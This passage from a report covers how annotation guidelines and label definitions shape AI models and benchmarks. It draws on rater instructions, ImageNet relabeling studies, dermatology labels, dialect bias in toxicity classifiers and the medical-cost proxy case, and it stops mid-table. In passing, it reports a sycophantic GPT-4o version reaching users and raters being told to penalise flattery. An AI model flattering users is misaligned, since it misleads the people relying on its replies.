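Companies have also written longer documents that explain how to handle conflicts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) described how its models should behave, partly to guide the people who label data for RLHF. Parts of it came from documents OpenAI had already used for that purpose, so it made some earlier labeling decisions public. OpenAI was also working on ways for models to learn from the document directly, which would move more of the interpretation from annotators to models. The *Model Spec* (2025) says OpenAI will keep updating it, so a team that pools labels from different periods needs to know which version each annotator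 used.

A grading rubric is even more specific. It lists what a good response to a particular request should contain, often with points for each item. If a rubric for a medical question gives five points for accuracy and one for a kind tone, its writer has already decided how to weigh them. The annotator only decides whether the response meets each criterion, which can still be hard, as the earlier comparison of checklists and overall verdicts showed. Responses also earn points only for things the rubric's writer thought of, so a warning about a danger the writer didn't expect may earn nothing.

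Written guidelines can also leave unclear whose view the labels should reflect. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample from a company that supplies contractors to AI developers, states that the aim is to learn which responses people prefer and why, which calls for descriptive annotation. It then says that meeting people's expectations "means providing helpful, accurate, and safe responses", which is prescriptive. An annotator who prefers a funny but slightly inaccurate answer could choose it under the first statement or reject it under the second.

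In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue that no amount of drafting will remove this kind of judgment. A principle such as "avoid harm" can be clear and still not determine which facts of a case matter, or how much weight the principle should have against "be helpful". Someone has to make those judgments, whether in the annotators' instructions, a rule for breaking ties or the way a team combines labels. A dataset can therefore appear to follow a set of principles when many of its answers were determined by other decisions, which nobody can recover from the labels.

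The argument that written principles can't settle every case is convincing, but it doesn't show how many cases they leave open. Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that detailed guidelines can remove a great deal of discretion. Razeghi's objection to audits that use only fixed pairs of responses is stronger. A chatbot given an ambiguous request may ask a question, give a tentative answer or refuse. If both responses in a pair try to answer, the label can't show whether asking a question would have been better.

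Another option is to collect and use annotators' reasons. In the privacy dataset described earlier, Tamber and colleagues required a written explanation for every preference. They note that reward models usually learn only from the final choice. They instead showed the explanations to a language model while it scored new responses to the same request, and found that this could work better than a reward model trained on the annotations. Unlike a bare preference, an explanation such as "it told her boss about the diagnosis" identifies what to avoid in the next response.

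The annotators agreed fairly well on which response was better, with a kappa of 0.61. The explanations may have helped by making people think, but the experiment had no comparison group without them. The team had also kept only pairs for which most of its model judges agreed on the better response, and it dropped annotations that people marked as unsure.

### What OpenAI tells its raters now

AI companies publish much less about the instructions they give annotators than about how their models should behave. Much of what is known about OpenAI's current practice comes from leaks to the news site 404 Media. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of possible responses. 송 (2026) gives the rating scale as 1 to 7 in *오픈AI '프로젝트 릴리', 계약직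 수백명이 챗GPT 대화 채점…비밀 요청도 뚫렸다*, a Korean report on the same leak.

The summary addresses a problem that Ouyang and colleagues raised in 2022, that annotators are not the users and may misread what the users wanted. If two raters score a response differently, their summaries can show whether they disagreed about the response or about the request. Raters sometimes also see an overview of what the user has previously asked ChatGPT about, so they can judge what is better for that person rather than for an average user.

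One of the guides defines an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The contractors are also supposed to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, but they may disagree about which replies are "appropriately" warm. If a user shares a bad poem, one rater may find the reply warm and another may find it flattering.

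Other rules leave less room for raters' own judgment. According to 凤凰网, raters check for condescension, flattery and too many emojis, and ChatGPT may not claim human experiences. It can write that it found some information, but not "I know what that feels like". Many people might find that sentence comforting, and an Anthropic crowdworker could have rewarded it in 2022, but OpenAI's raters must mark it down regardless of how they feel about it. OpenAI made that decision itself and wrote it down, though only for its contractors.

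The same account quotes a rater who found that the guides changed often and contradicted themselves. If so, a score of 5 may not mean the same thing in May as it did in March, and raters must use their own judgment where two rules conflict. This is one rater's description, and the leaked documents concern one company. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review.

Even a clear guide affects the labels only if people apply it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that some of OpenAI's projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, and that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. A label made this way records another chatbot's preference, and agreement may rise if many contractors use the same chatbot. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. OpenAI's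 contractors are not allowed to use detection software because it is unreliable. Reviewers are also not allowed to tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their use of AI. An honest contractor who writes like a chatbot would therefore have trouble finding out what to change.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst, and doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of raters. The Bradley–Terry formula can be used to roughly estimate the effect. If sincere annotators prefer one response 80% of the time, the reward gap is 1.39. If a fifth of annotators choose at random, that response is chosen 74% of the time and the gap falls to 1.05. If that fifth instead always reverse their preference, it is chosen 68% of the time and the gap falls to 0.75. One such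 annotator among hundreds would barely change the result, and even a fifth would weaken the preference without reversing it. But when annotators are closely split, a few votes can decide which response the reward model learns to favour.

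## How labeling choices pass into models and escape their tests

One contractor choosing chatbot responses at random does little damage, because random errors tend to cancel out when a model learns from many labels. Errors that annotators share do not cancel out. If they all interpret "toxic" in the same unintended way, the model learns that interpretation, which also counts as correct on a test set labeled the same way.

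### Why random errors wash out

Suppose annotators label comments as toxic (1) or not toxic (0), and carelessness flips each label with probability $e$. An annotator then records "toxic" either by correctly labeling a toxic comment or by mislabeling a harmless one. For a comment with text $x$,

$$P(\text{label}=1 \mid x) = (1-e)\,P(\text{true}=1 \mid x) + e\,[1 - P(\text{true}=1 \mid x)]$$

$$= e + (1-2e)\,P(\text{true}=1 \mid x)$$

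Here the "true" label means the label under the intended definition. It has a probability because the text alone may not determine it, for example when the rest of the thread is missing.

If $e$ is 20%, a comment with a 90% chance of being toxic gets the label "toxic" 74% of the time, and one with a 30% chance gets it 38% of the time. A comment at exactly 50% stays at 50%. As long as $e$ is below one half, every comment stays on its original side of 50%, so a model that learns the noisy probabilities perfectly makes the same yes-or-no decisions as one trained on clean labels. However, the flips bring comments closer to 50%, to 0.6 of their original distance in this example. More data solves this problem, but telling which side a comment is on takes roughly 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²).

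This requires mistakes to be equally likely in both directions. If annotators never flag a harmless comment but miss 30% of toxic ones at random, the chance of a "toxic" label is only 0.7 times the true probability. That chance passes 50% only when the true probability is above 71%, so the model becomes too lenient no matter how many labels the team collects. Annotators who give unclear comments the benefit of the doubt could cause this.

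Suppose the team wants to label a comment toxic only if it attacks someone, but annotators consistently mark every comment that contains a slur, including those that quote a slur to condemn it. For those quoting comments, the chance of a flipped label is 100% rather than 20%. The best possible model of these labels will label them toxic, and adding more comments or annotators only makes this outcome more certain.

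The result assumes an ideal learner. A real model might fail to distinguish quoted slurs from other comments, and so reproduce the annotators' definition only in part or extend it to comments the annotators would not have flagged.

### A perfect score on the wrong definition

Suppose the two definitions disagree on 5% of 10,000 test comments. One group of users, who often describe abuse they have received, wrote 1,000 of the comments, and the definitions disagree on 20% of those. Suppose also that a model has learned the annotators' definition perfectly.

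| Who wrote the comments | Comments | Definitions disagree | Score on the test labels | Score by the intended definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 80% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 300 | 100% | 96.7% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 100% | 95% |

The model is wrong about the group's comments six times as often as about other people's, yet its test score is 100% for both when broken down by group. Another model that followed the intended definition perfectly would score only 95%, so a team choosing by test score would reject it.

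Random mistakes in a test set instead lower a good model's score. If carelessness flips 5% of the test labels, a model that is always right scores about 95%. In general, if a fraction $e$ of the labels is flipped, a model that is right a fraction $a$ of the time scores $e + (1-2e)a$ on average. The flips shrink the differences between models' average scores but keep the models in the same order.

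*TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating clinical AI, describes the same danger in medicine. If doctors have underdiagnosed a disease in one group of patients, a model can look accurate because it repeats their bias, while a model that detects the disease may look inaccurate.

Researchers can detect an error caused by a labeling choice only by testing the model on labels made in a different way. Balagopalan and colleagues detected the effect of factual labels on their models by testing them against normative labels. Not every labeling choice has this kind of effect, though. The models Kern and colleagues trained did no better on test labels collected with the same screen design as their training labels than on labels from other designs.

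### Tests by the same annotators

Many language benchmarks ask crowdworkers to write the test questions as well as the answers, so their habits can enter the data through both. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions mostly written by a small number of people. Giving a model the identity of each question's writer raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. They also tested models on questions by writers whose work was not in the training data. For all five groups of these writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split.

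The smallest of these groups had written only about 44 questions, so the size of each drop is uncertain. The new writers' questions might also have been harder. To check, Geva and colleagues took the five most productive writers and moved a few of each writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, apparently because the model had needed examples of how each person wrote. Adding a writer's examples made little difference on MNLI, a much larger dataset. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets.

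Testing a model on data from different annotators wouldn't help if both sets of annotators had read the same misleading instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 language benchmarks with the example questions in their instructions. On average, 72.7% of a benchmark's examples shared one pattern of wording, and about 60% of the questions crowdworkers wrote had the same pattern. MC-TACO, for instance, is meant to test common sense about time. All its examples about the duration of events used "how long", as did 87.6% of the resulting test questions, although people can also ask about "the duration of" something. When the team collected new questions for two of the benchmarks without showing any examples, the pattern was much less common.

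They measured the effect on models for seven of the benchmarks. The table gives average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100.

| Training questions | Model size | Test questions with the pattern | Test questions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with the pattern | Smaller | 55.9 | 42.2 |
| Only those with the pattern | Larger | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| All | Smaller | 56.4 | 52.4 |
| All | Larger | 54.8 | 53.4 |

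Small models trained only on questions with the pattern did 24.5% worse, in relative terms, on questions without it, and large models did 8.3% worse. When the models were trained on all the training questions, the gaps were 7.1% and 2.6%.

These averages exaggerate the benefit of size, because the smaller models' figures include DROP, a numerical reasoning benchmark that the larger models did not take. A model trained only on DROP's usual questions, such as "how many yards", scored 75.7 on questions of that kind but 31.8 on the others. Without DROP, the smaller models' gap in the first row shrinks from 13.7 points to 8.6. When Parmar and colleagues used all the training data, the DROP gap disappeared, and the larger models did worse on examples without the pattern in three benchmarks but better in the other three. Their conclusion that such patterns often inflate scores is therefore well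 supported for small models but only weakly supported for larger ones.

The scores come from older models such as T5 and BART, and a current model may well handle any wording. But better models don't fix the test sets' failure of content validity, because the questions are as narrow as they were. Even a perfect score on MC-TACO's duration questions would mainly show that a model can answer "how long" questions.

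### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet-1k is the best-studied case of labels shaping both models and tests. It is a selection of 1,000 ImageNet categories that became the standard measure of progress in image recognition. Researchers usually use its 50,000 validation images as the test set when reporting accuracy.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's images got their labels. ImageNet's makers searched the web for each category, such as a breed of dog, and used the search term as the proposed label for every picture the search returned. Crowdworkers then saw a grid of these pictures with a description of the category, and ticked each picture that contained an object of that category. They were told to ignore other objects, never chose between labels, and did not know what the other categories were.

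ImageNet workers answered the question "Is there one of these in the picture?", but researchers later used the answers as if the question had been "What is this a picture of?" A worker shown a terrier and the name of a similar breed will probably tick the picture, not knowing that ImageNet-1k distinguishes 24 kinds of terrier.

Tsipras and colleagues repeated the original task on 10,000 validation images, but asked workers about several plausible labels for each image, one at a time. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. When other workers saw the candidate labels together and had to choose one for the main object, they settled on far fewer labels. More than a fifth of the images contained objects from several categories, and in nearly a third of those, most workers thought the main object was something other than the official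 label. For example, a picture labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, might mostly show a military uniform.

Models still predicted the official label for such pictures much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. Tsipras and colleagues infer that the models had learned quirks of the dataset, for example that pictures of a uniform with a spiked helmet tend to be labeled as the helmet. Learning these quirks raises ImageNet accuracy, but someone who wants to know what a picture mainly shows gets the wrong answer.

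### Retesting with new images

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set. The best model they tested dropped from 83% to 72%, a loss equal to about five years of progress at the time.

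The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than older ones did. If researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over the years, the newest models should have lost the most. Each additional point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues suspected small differences in human annotation instead. Each new image had a "selection frequency", the share of workers who marked it as belonging to its category. The team used different rules to make three test sets from the same pool of images, and removed wrongly labeled images by hand.

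| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images that at least 70% of workers ticked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most-ticked images in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labeled images from the same website, yet the choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, as large as the accuracy range across nearly all the neural networks tested. Someone had to decide how obvious a picture must be to count as correct, and that decision affected the scores as much as years of research on models.

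The first rule should have made the new images as easy to recognise as the old ones, so the drop of 11.8 points still needed an explanation. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to the use of only about ten workers per image. Suppose 90% of workers would tick a clear image, 60% would tick a doubtful one, and an image gets eight ticks out of ten. If it comes from ImageNet, where earlier workers have removed most doubtful images and 80% are clear, it has an 86% chance of being clear. If it comes from raw search results, of which only 30% are clear, the chance is 41%, because more of the images with eight ticks are doubtful ones that got them by luck. Matching new images to old ones by their ticks therefore makes the new test set harder.

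Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image and found average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of their estimated 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. The original team's data also supported this account, because using five workers per image instead of ten widened the drop from 12 points to 14.

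The two teams agree that the new images were harder and that models are sensitive to this, but they disagree about why the images were harder. Recht and colleagues thought the most likely reason was the subjectivity of annotation, including who the workers were, what they earned and how the task looked. Engstrom and colleagues showed that most of the drop would occur even if workers' standards had not changed, so their explanation is better for most of it. Changing standards could still account for some of the rest because, as Engstrom and colleagues point out, the old images had passed both the original and the new workers' standards, while the new images had passed only the new workers' standards.

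### Retesting with new labels

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) kept the old images and replaced the labels. Workers saw up to eight candidate labels at once and said whether each was present, and the Dawid–Skene method combined five workers' answers. An image could keep several labels, and a model's top answer counted as correct if it matched any of them.

Early progress on ImageNet was largely real when measured against the new labels. Among the less accurate half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the more accurate half, the gain was only 0.51 points. Some of the best models' predictions matched the new labels better than the original labels did.

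The category "desktop computer" shows where some of the other gains came from. Most of its pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which have their own ImageNet categories. A model that recognised every object and picked one correct label at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time, so they had learned something about which of several correct labels the original procedure recorded. Each category has only 50 validation images, a small sample, but the best models also did better than random choice among correct labels across 253 ambiguous categories.

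Recht and colleagues had repeated the original labeling procedure, which probably explains why progress still carried over fully to their new images. Workers again only confirmed a label that came from the search term, so a model that had learned to guess the search term would benefit on both test sets. The new images could show whether a model had memorised the old ones, but detecting whether it had learned the labeling procedure would require labels made in a different way.

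The new labels have their own weakness, because the candidates came from the original labels and from image models. When all six of the chosen models agreed with the original label, as they did for about half the images, Beyer and colleagues kept it without asking human labelers. Any ImageNet mistake that all six models shared would have stayed in the new labels.

### Where ImageNet stands now

All those scores are from 2020 or earlier. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026) provides new labels by seven trained annotators for all 50,000 validation images. It reports that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images needed several labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 categories. Most researchers still use the original labels from 2012.

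The table shows the accuracy of two general vision-language models (GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL) and two image classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. The last two columns cover images that need only one label.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Images whose original label was right | Images whose original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 78.9% | 45.7% |
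| EffNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 36.3% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |

The classifiers score far higher than the two general models where the original label was right, and about ten points lower where it was wrong. This would be expected if the classifiers had learned the mistakes along with the categories, since their training images were labeled the same way. Another possible reason is that the annotators could see suggestions from similar general models while checking their labels, and may sometimes have deferred to them.

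The new labels also depend on decisions about what to count. Annotators first labeled every object they could find, but the results depended on how hard each person looked, so the team limited the task to objects that people notice immediately. They also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun and a face in a mirror as a face. Estimates of the share of images that need several labels range from 11% to 33.3% across five relabeling projects, partly because each project made such choices differently.

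### Uncertain diagnoses

Even experts may not know the correct label for a photograph of a skin condition. A dermatologist often gives a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain what they see, and colleagues may give different lists. Standard evaluation merges the lists into a single diagnosis and treats it as certain.

Treating the leading diagnosis as certain can overstate one model's accuracy and understate another's. Suppose a test has 100 cases. In 60 of them, the leading diagnosis has a 95% chance of being right. In the other 40, it has a 55% chance and a single alternative has the remaining 45%. A model that always names the leading diagnosis scores 100%, but we should expect it to be right in only 79 cases (57 + 22). A model that names the leading diagnosis in the first 60 cases and the alternative in the other 40 scores 60%, but we should expect it to be right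 in 75 (57 + 18). The models' scores therefore differ by 40 points, while their expected accuracy differs by 4.

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to keep the uncertainty in the diagnoses. Their method generates many sets of probabilities for the possible conditions, all compatible with what the dermatologists wrote. It scores the model against each set and averages the results. The spread of the scores shows how far they depend on unsettled diagnoses. They found substantial uncertainty in a large portion of their dataset and reported that standard evaluation severely overestimated performance. Scores could change by several percentage points. The method takes the dermatologists' opinions as its evidence, so it can't detect a mistake that they all make.

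More recent tests of dermatology AI still have this problem. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 716 public cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. All three considered the photographs good enough to judge in only 318. Each doctor's separate diagnoses also had to be reconstructed from the format in which the public dataset stored them, which left 78 cases. The storage format made the test harder and its reference diagnoses less certain, because the dermatologists had been less confident and had listed more possible conditions in these 78 cases than in the 240 that dropped out.

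A larger comparison used 1,117 standardized cases and 652 physicians. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, a modern AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but did not match expert dermatologists. The comparison focused on skin cancer and used different cases, so it can't show how much earlier scores were inflated.

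### Labels used for another purpose

Labels that are correct for the team that made them can be wrong for the next team that uses them, as with the "poisonous" label in the mushroom dataset. In the example of the 10,000 comments, the 5% error arose because the annotators' definition differed from the intended one. The same labels would have a different error rate for a new user who intended another definition.

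Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars, in which a crater counted as fresh only if it was missing from an earlier image of the same place and present in a later one. This is a sensible way to date a crater, but it excludes recent craters with no earlier image. A model trained to recognise "fresh" craters from their appearance would therefore learn from some fresh craters labeled as not fresh. Anyone who used the labels to estimate how often meteorites hit Mars would undercount impacts unless they allowed for the missing images.

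UCI Adult, a table of census records, was originally used to demonstrate a data visualisation tool and is now a standard machine learning benchmark. Its label records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. A method that predicts this label well and treats groups equally by this measure could still be unfair in deciding who gets a loan, because having a high income is not the same as repaying debts reliably.

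Someone reusing a dataset often can't tell whether it suits their purpose. Högberg and colleagues complain that ImageNet-1k's documentation doesn't explain enough about its sources, categories and annotators for others to judge. In hospital records, the same label may mean somewhat different things at different hospitals. Sometimes researchers have no alternative dataset. Högberg and colleagues cite one for personalised cancer immunotherapy that stayed in use despite doubts about its accuracy, because it was the only working benchmark for the task.

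Reuse can also spread errors to new benchmarks. Volkov and colleagues examined six test sets that use ImageNet's categories, including the one by Recht and colleagues. Among images on which two very different models agreed, they measured how often the label differed from the models' answer. The rate was 11.2% in the set by Recht and colleagues, compared with 4.7% in ImageNet. Across the six sets, it was 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's. Volkov and colleagues conclude that the newer sets "inherit and amplify" labeling errors. The comparison supports "inherit" but not "amplify", because they used their corrected labels for ImageNet and uncorrected labels for the other six.

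They also warn about benchmarks that take their labels from the models under test. If a model labels every toy gun as a gun and its answers become the ground truth, it will score perfectly on toy guns, and a model that calls them toys will lose points.

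## Harms traced to what a label was taken to mean

A model can learn a debatable definition without harming anyone. To blame a labeling decision for a harm, a critic has to show that another reasonable definition would have produced different labels, that those labels would have produced a different model, and that the different model would have changed what happened to people.

The alternative definition has to be reasonable, because an absurd one would also change the labels. Each later step between label and harm can fail. Suppose a model gives one group's harmless comments an average toxicity score of 0.18 and everyone else's 0.10. If a site removes only comments above 0.80, the difference may never cause a comment to be removed. A human reviewer may also reverse the model's decisions. The same harm can also have a different cause, such as too few training examples from the group, which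 better definitions would not fix.

| Case | Different labels? | Different model? | Different outcome for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech labels and African American English | Yes, in an experiment | Partly, with labels changed by a program | Not measured |
| Medical cost used as a label for medical need | Yes | Yes | Yes for who would be selected for care, but not for their later health |
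| Reference labels for radiology tools | Yes for one tool | Not tested | Not measured |
| A detector of subtle hate speech | Not tested | Not tested | Users saw false alarms |

Two cases from earlier sections also don't clearly trace a real-world harm to how a label was interpreted. Models trained on factual labels were harsher than models trained on normative ones, but the rules they applied were invented and nobody enforced them. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached real users, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its sycophancy can't be confidently attributed to the labels.

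### Hate speech labels and African American English

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English common among Black Americans. Some of its ordinary expressions contain words that outsiders consider rude. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using two sentences that AAE speakers understand as harmless. Perspective, a comment-scoring service, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%.

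The team studied two widely used datasets of tweets. Crowdworkers had labeled about 25,000 tweets in the first as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. A program estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE). That estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

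The team then trained a classifier on each dataset and ran both classifiers on two other collections of tweets. In one collection, the program estimated the dialect of each tweet. In the other, the users had reported their own race.

| Measure | AAE, or Black authors | White-aligned English, or white authors |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets wrongly called "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Tweets wrongly called "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
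| Average probability of "offensive", by estimated dialect | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| Average probability of "abusive", by estimated dialect | 24.6% | 11.4% |
| Average probability of "offensive", by reported race | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Average probability of "abusive", by reported race | 10.8% | 7.4% |

In the first two rows, "wrongly" means contrary to the crowdworkers' labels. If the crowdworkers were too quick to call AAE offensive, the real error rates are higher. The other rows don't use labels, so they show bias only if tweets in the two dialects are equally offensive on average, which Sap and colleagues explicitly assume.

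Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The first classifier agreed with the crowdworkers on 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones, so a team comparing accuracy might have concluded that it served AAE speakers better. The classifier was wrong about 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets but only 5.7% of all AAE tweets. Non-offensive tweets can therefore have made up at most about 12% of the AAE test tweets (0.057/0.463), which means crowdworkers had labeled at least 87% of them offensive.

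### Telling annotators about dialect

Sap and colleagues had new crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets to see whether the labels could have come out differently. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third read that the author was probably Black. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

| What workers saw | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
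|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Estimated dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's probable race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the ratings for "anyone", but only information about race did so for "you". The wording of the question had a larger effect. In the group that saw only the tweet, replacing "anyone" with "you" lowered the figure by 15.6 points, compared with 12.4 points for mentioning race.

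The instructions for the two informed groups also explained that certain words are "usually less toxic" when a member of a minority uses them, and the instructions about race included worked examples. These groups were therefore following different guidelines. The experiment is good evidence that another definition would have changed the labels, but weaker evidence that annotators change their minds just from learning who is speaking. Sap and colleagues also suggest that some workers may have answered leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

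They did not train a model on the new labels, but a later experiment offers partial evidence of the effect of relabeling. According to the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) used GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English, then relabeled a tweet as non-toxic if its rewritten version counted as non-toxic. A model trained on the revised labels wrongly flagged fewer AAE tweets. But a program had made these labels, and the researchers warned against using the method in practice because of GPT-3's limitations.

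### Objections to the dialect findings

The choice of tweets, as well as the definition of "offensive", could have caused the bias. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a model could learn to associate AAE with abuse even from perfect labels. The makers of the smaller dataset began their search for tweets with 1,000 terms from an online list of hate speech. If harmless AAE tweets rarely contain those terms, few will enter the dataset, and the model will have little chance to learn what they look like. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found bias in the same direction with all five datasets they tested, so it isn't limited to one team's labels. Their result doesn't show how much of the bias comes from the labeling and how much from the choice of tweets.

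*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) also questions the use of dialect as a proxy for race. The program that estimates dialect was trained on tweets matched to census data about where people live, and it may have picked up stereotypes from them. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.21 with self-reported race in Sap and colleagues' data. The survey cites a study that instead inferred users' race from their Twitter profiles and found that two words usually associated with AAE were more strongly associated with white users. This weakens claims about particular words but doesn't overturn the main finding, since the classifiers also rated tweets by self-identified Black authors as more offensive.

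The alternative definition, which takes the speaker into account, is also disputed. A word can be friendly between two Black users and abusive from a stranger, so a definition that ignores the speaker will get one of these cases wrong. But a site usually doesn't know who is speaking, and someone could imitate a dialect to get abuse past a filter. According to the survey, mentioning race may also sometimes bring out annotators' prejudices instead of suppressing them. A site could reasonably tell annotators to judge African American English by its speakers' norms without asking them to guess each author's race, but Sap and colleagues did not test that version.

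The evidence about outcomes is the thinnest. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) describes people of color who keep spare accounts in case a platform suspends them for discussing discrimination. Jiang and Vosoughi found almost no academic research on complaints about such suspensions. Nobody has connected a particular suspension to how annotators understood "offensive" in either dataset.

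### Does the pattern hold in newer moderation models?

Recent audits still find false alarms, though the errors no longer always go in the same direction. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services flagged too many reclaimed slurs, replies that oppose hate speech, and posts about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, but missed hate expressed in coded language. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, gave AAE text toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as those it gave standard American English text. That average doesn't show how many harmless posts a site would remove, and Ghimire stresses that much of the harm depends on the score at which the site acts.

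To test the filters that screen requests to image generators, *Not Safe for All* (2026) translated 4,616 requests from standard American English into five other varieties, including AAE. One filter flagged too many harmless dialect requests, while OpenAI's moderation service missed toxic ones. Filter errors can therefore either block dialect speakers' own posts or leave them less protected from abuse. The translations were machine-made, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that synthetic AAE tends to understate the effects of the real dialect.

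In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out that making a filter less sensitive to a dialect, so that it wrongly flags fewer harmless messages, can also make it catch less of the abuse aimed at the dialect's speakers. Two of the three work for the company Tuteliq. The team tested five open systems, including two current moderation models, on harmful and harmless messages that look alike. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the harmful messages from the harmless ones. The test compared languages and did not include AAE.

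The problem can also affect chatbots that nobody uses for moderation. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises evidence that toxicity and quality filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American Language, a broader name for the dialect, from the text used to train language models. The dialect makes up as little as 0.007% of the documents in some large collections. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately on text in the dialect, and often scored it lower than equivalent text in mainstream English.

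These audits show how models behave, but none retrained a model after changing the definition behind its labels. A test that needs no retraining may now be possible. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, takes its policy as ordinary text, which *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes as a strength because anyone can inspect the policy. A researcher could add a sentence permitting reclaimed slurs and count how many decisions change. This would test the definition given to the model when it runs, but not the one its training labels followed.

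### When medical cost stood in for medical need

In the best-documented case, the labels came from insurance records, not annotators. This report includes it because Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), could change the label while keeping the patients, input data and training method the same, and then see who would be selected for care.

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. A commercial algorithm scored patients to find those who needed this help most. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients in the top 3% for the program, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It had learned to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

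The algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues scored patients' need for extra care by predicting their health costs. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The paper suggests several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Because of this cost gap, a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

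A test against the algorithm's own label would not have revealed this, because Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

The team then trained three new models, each to predict a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
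|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
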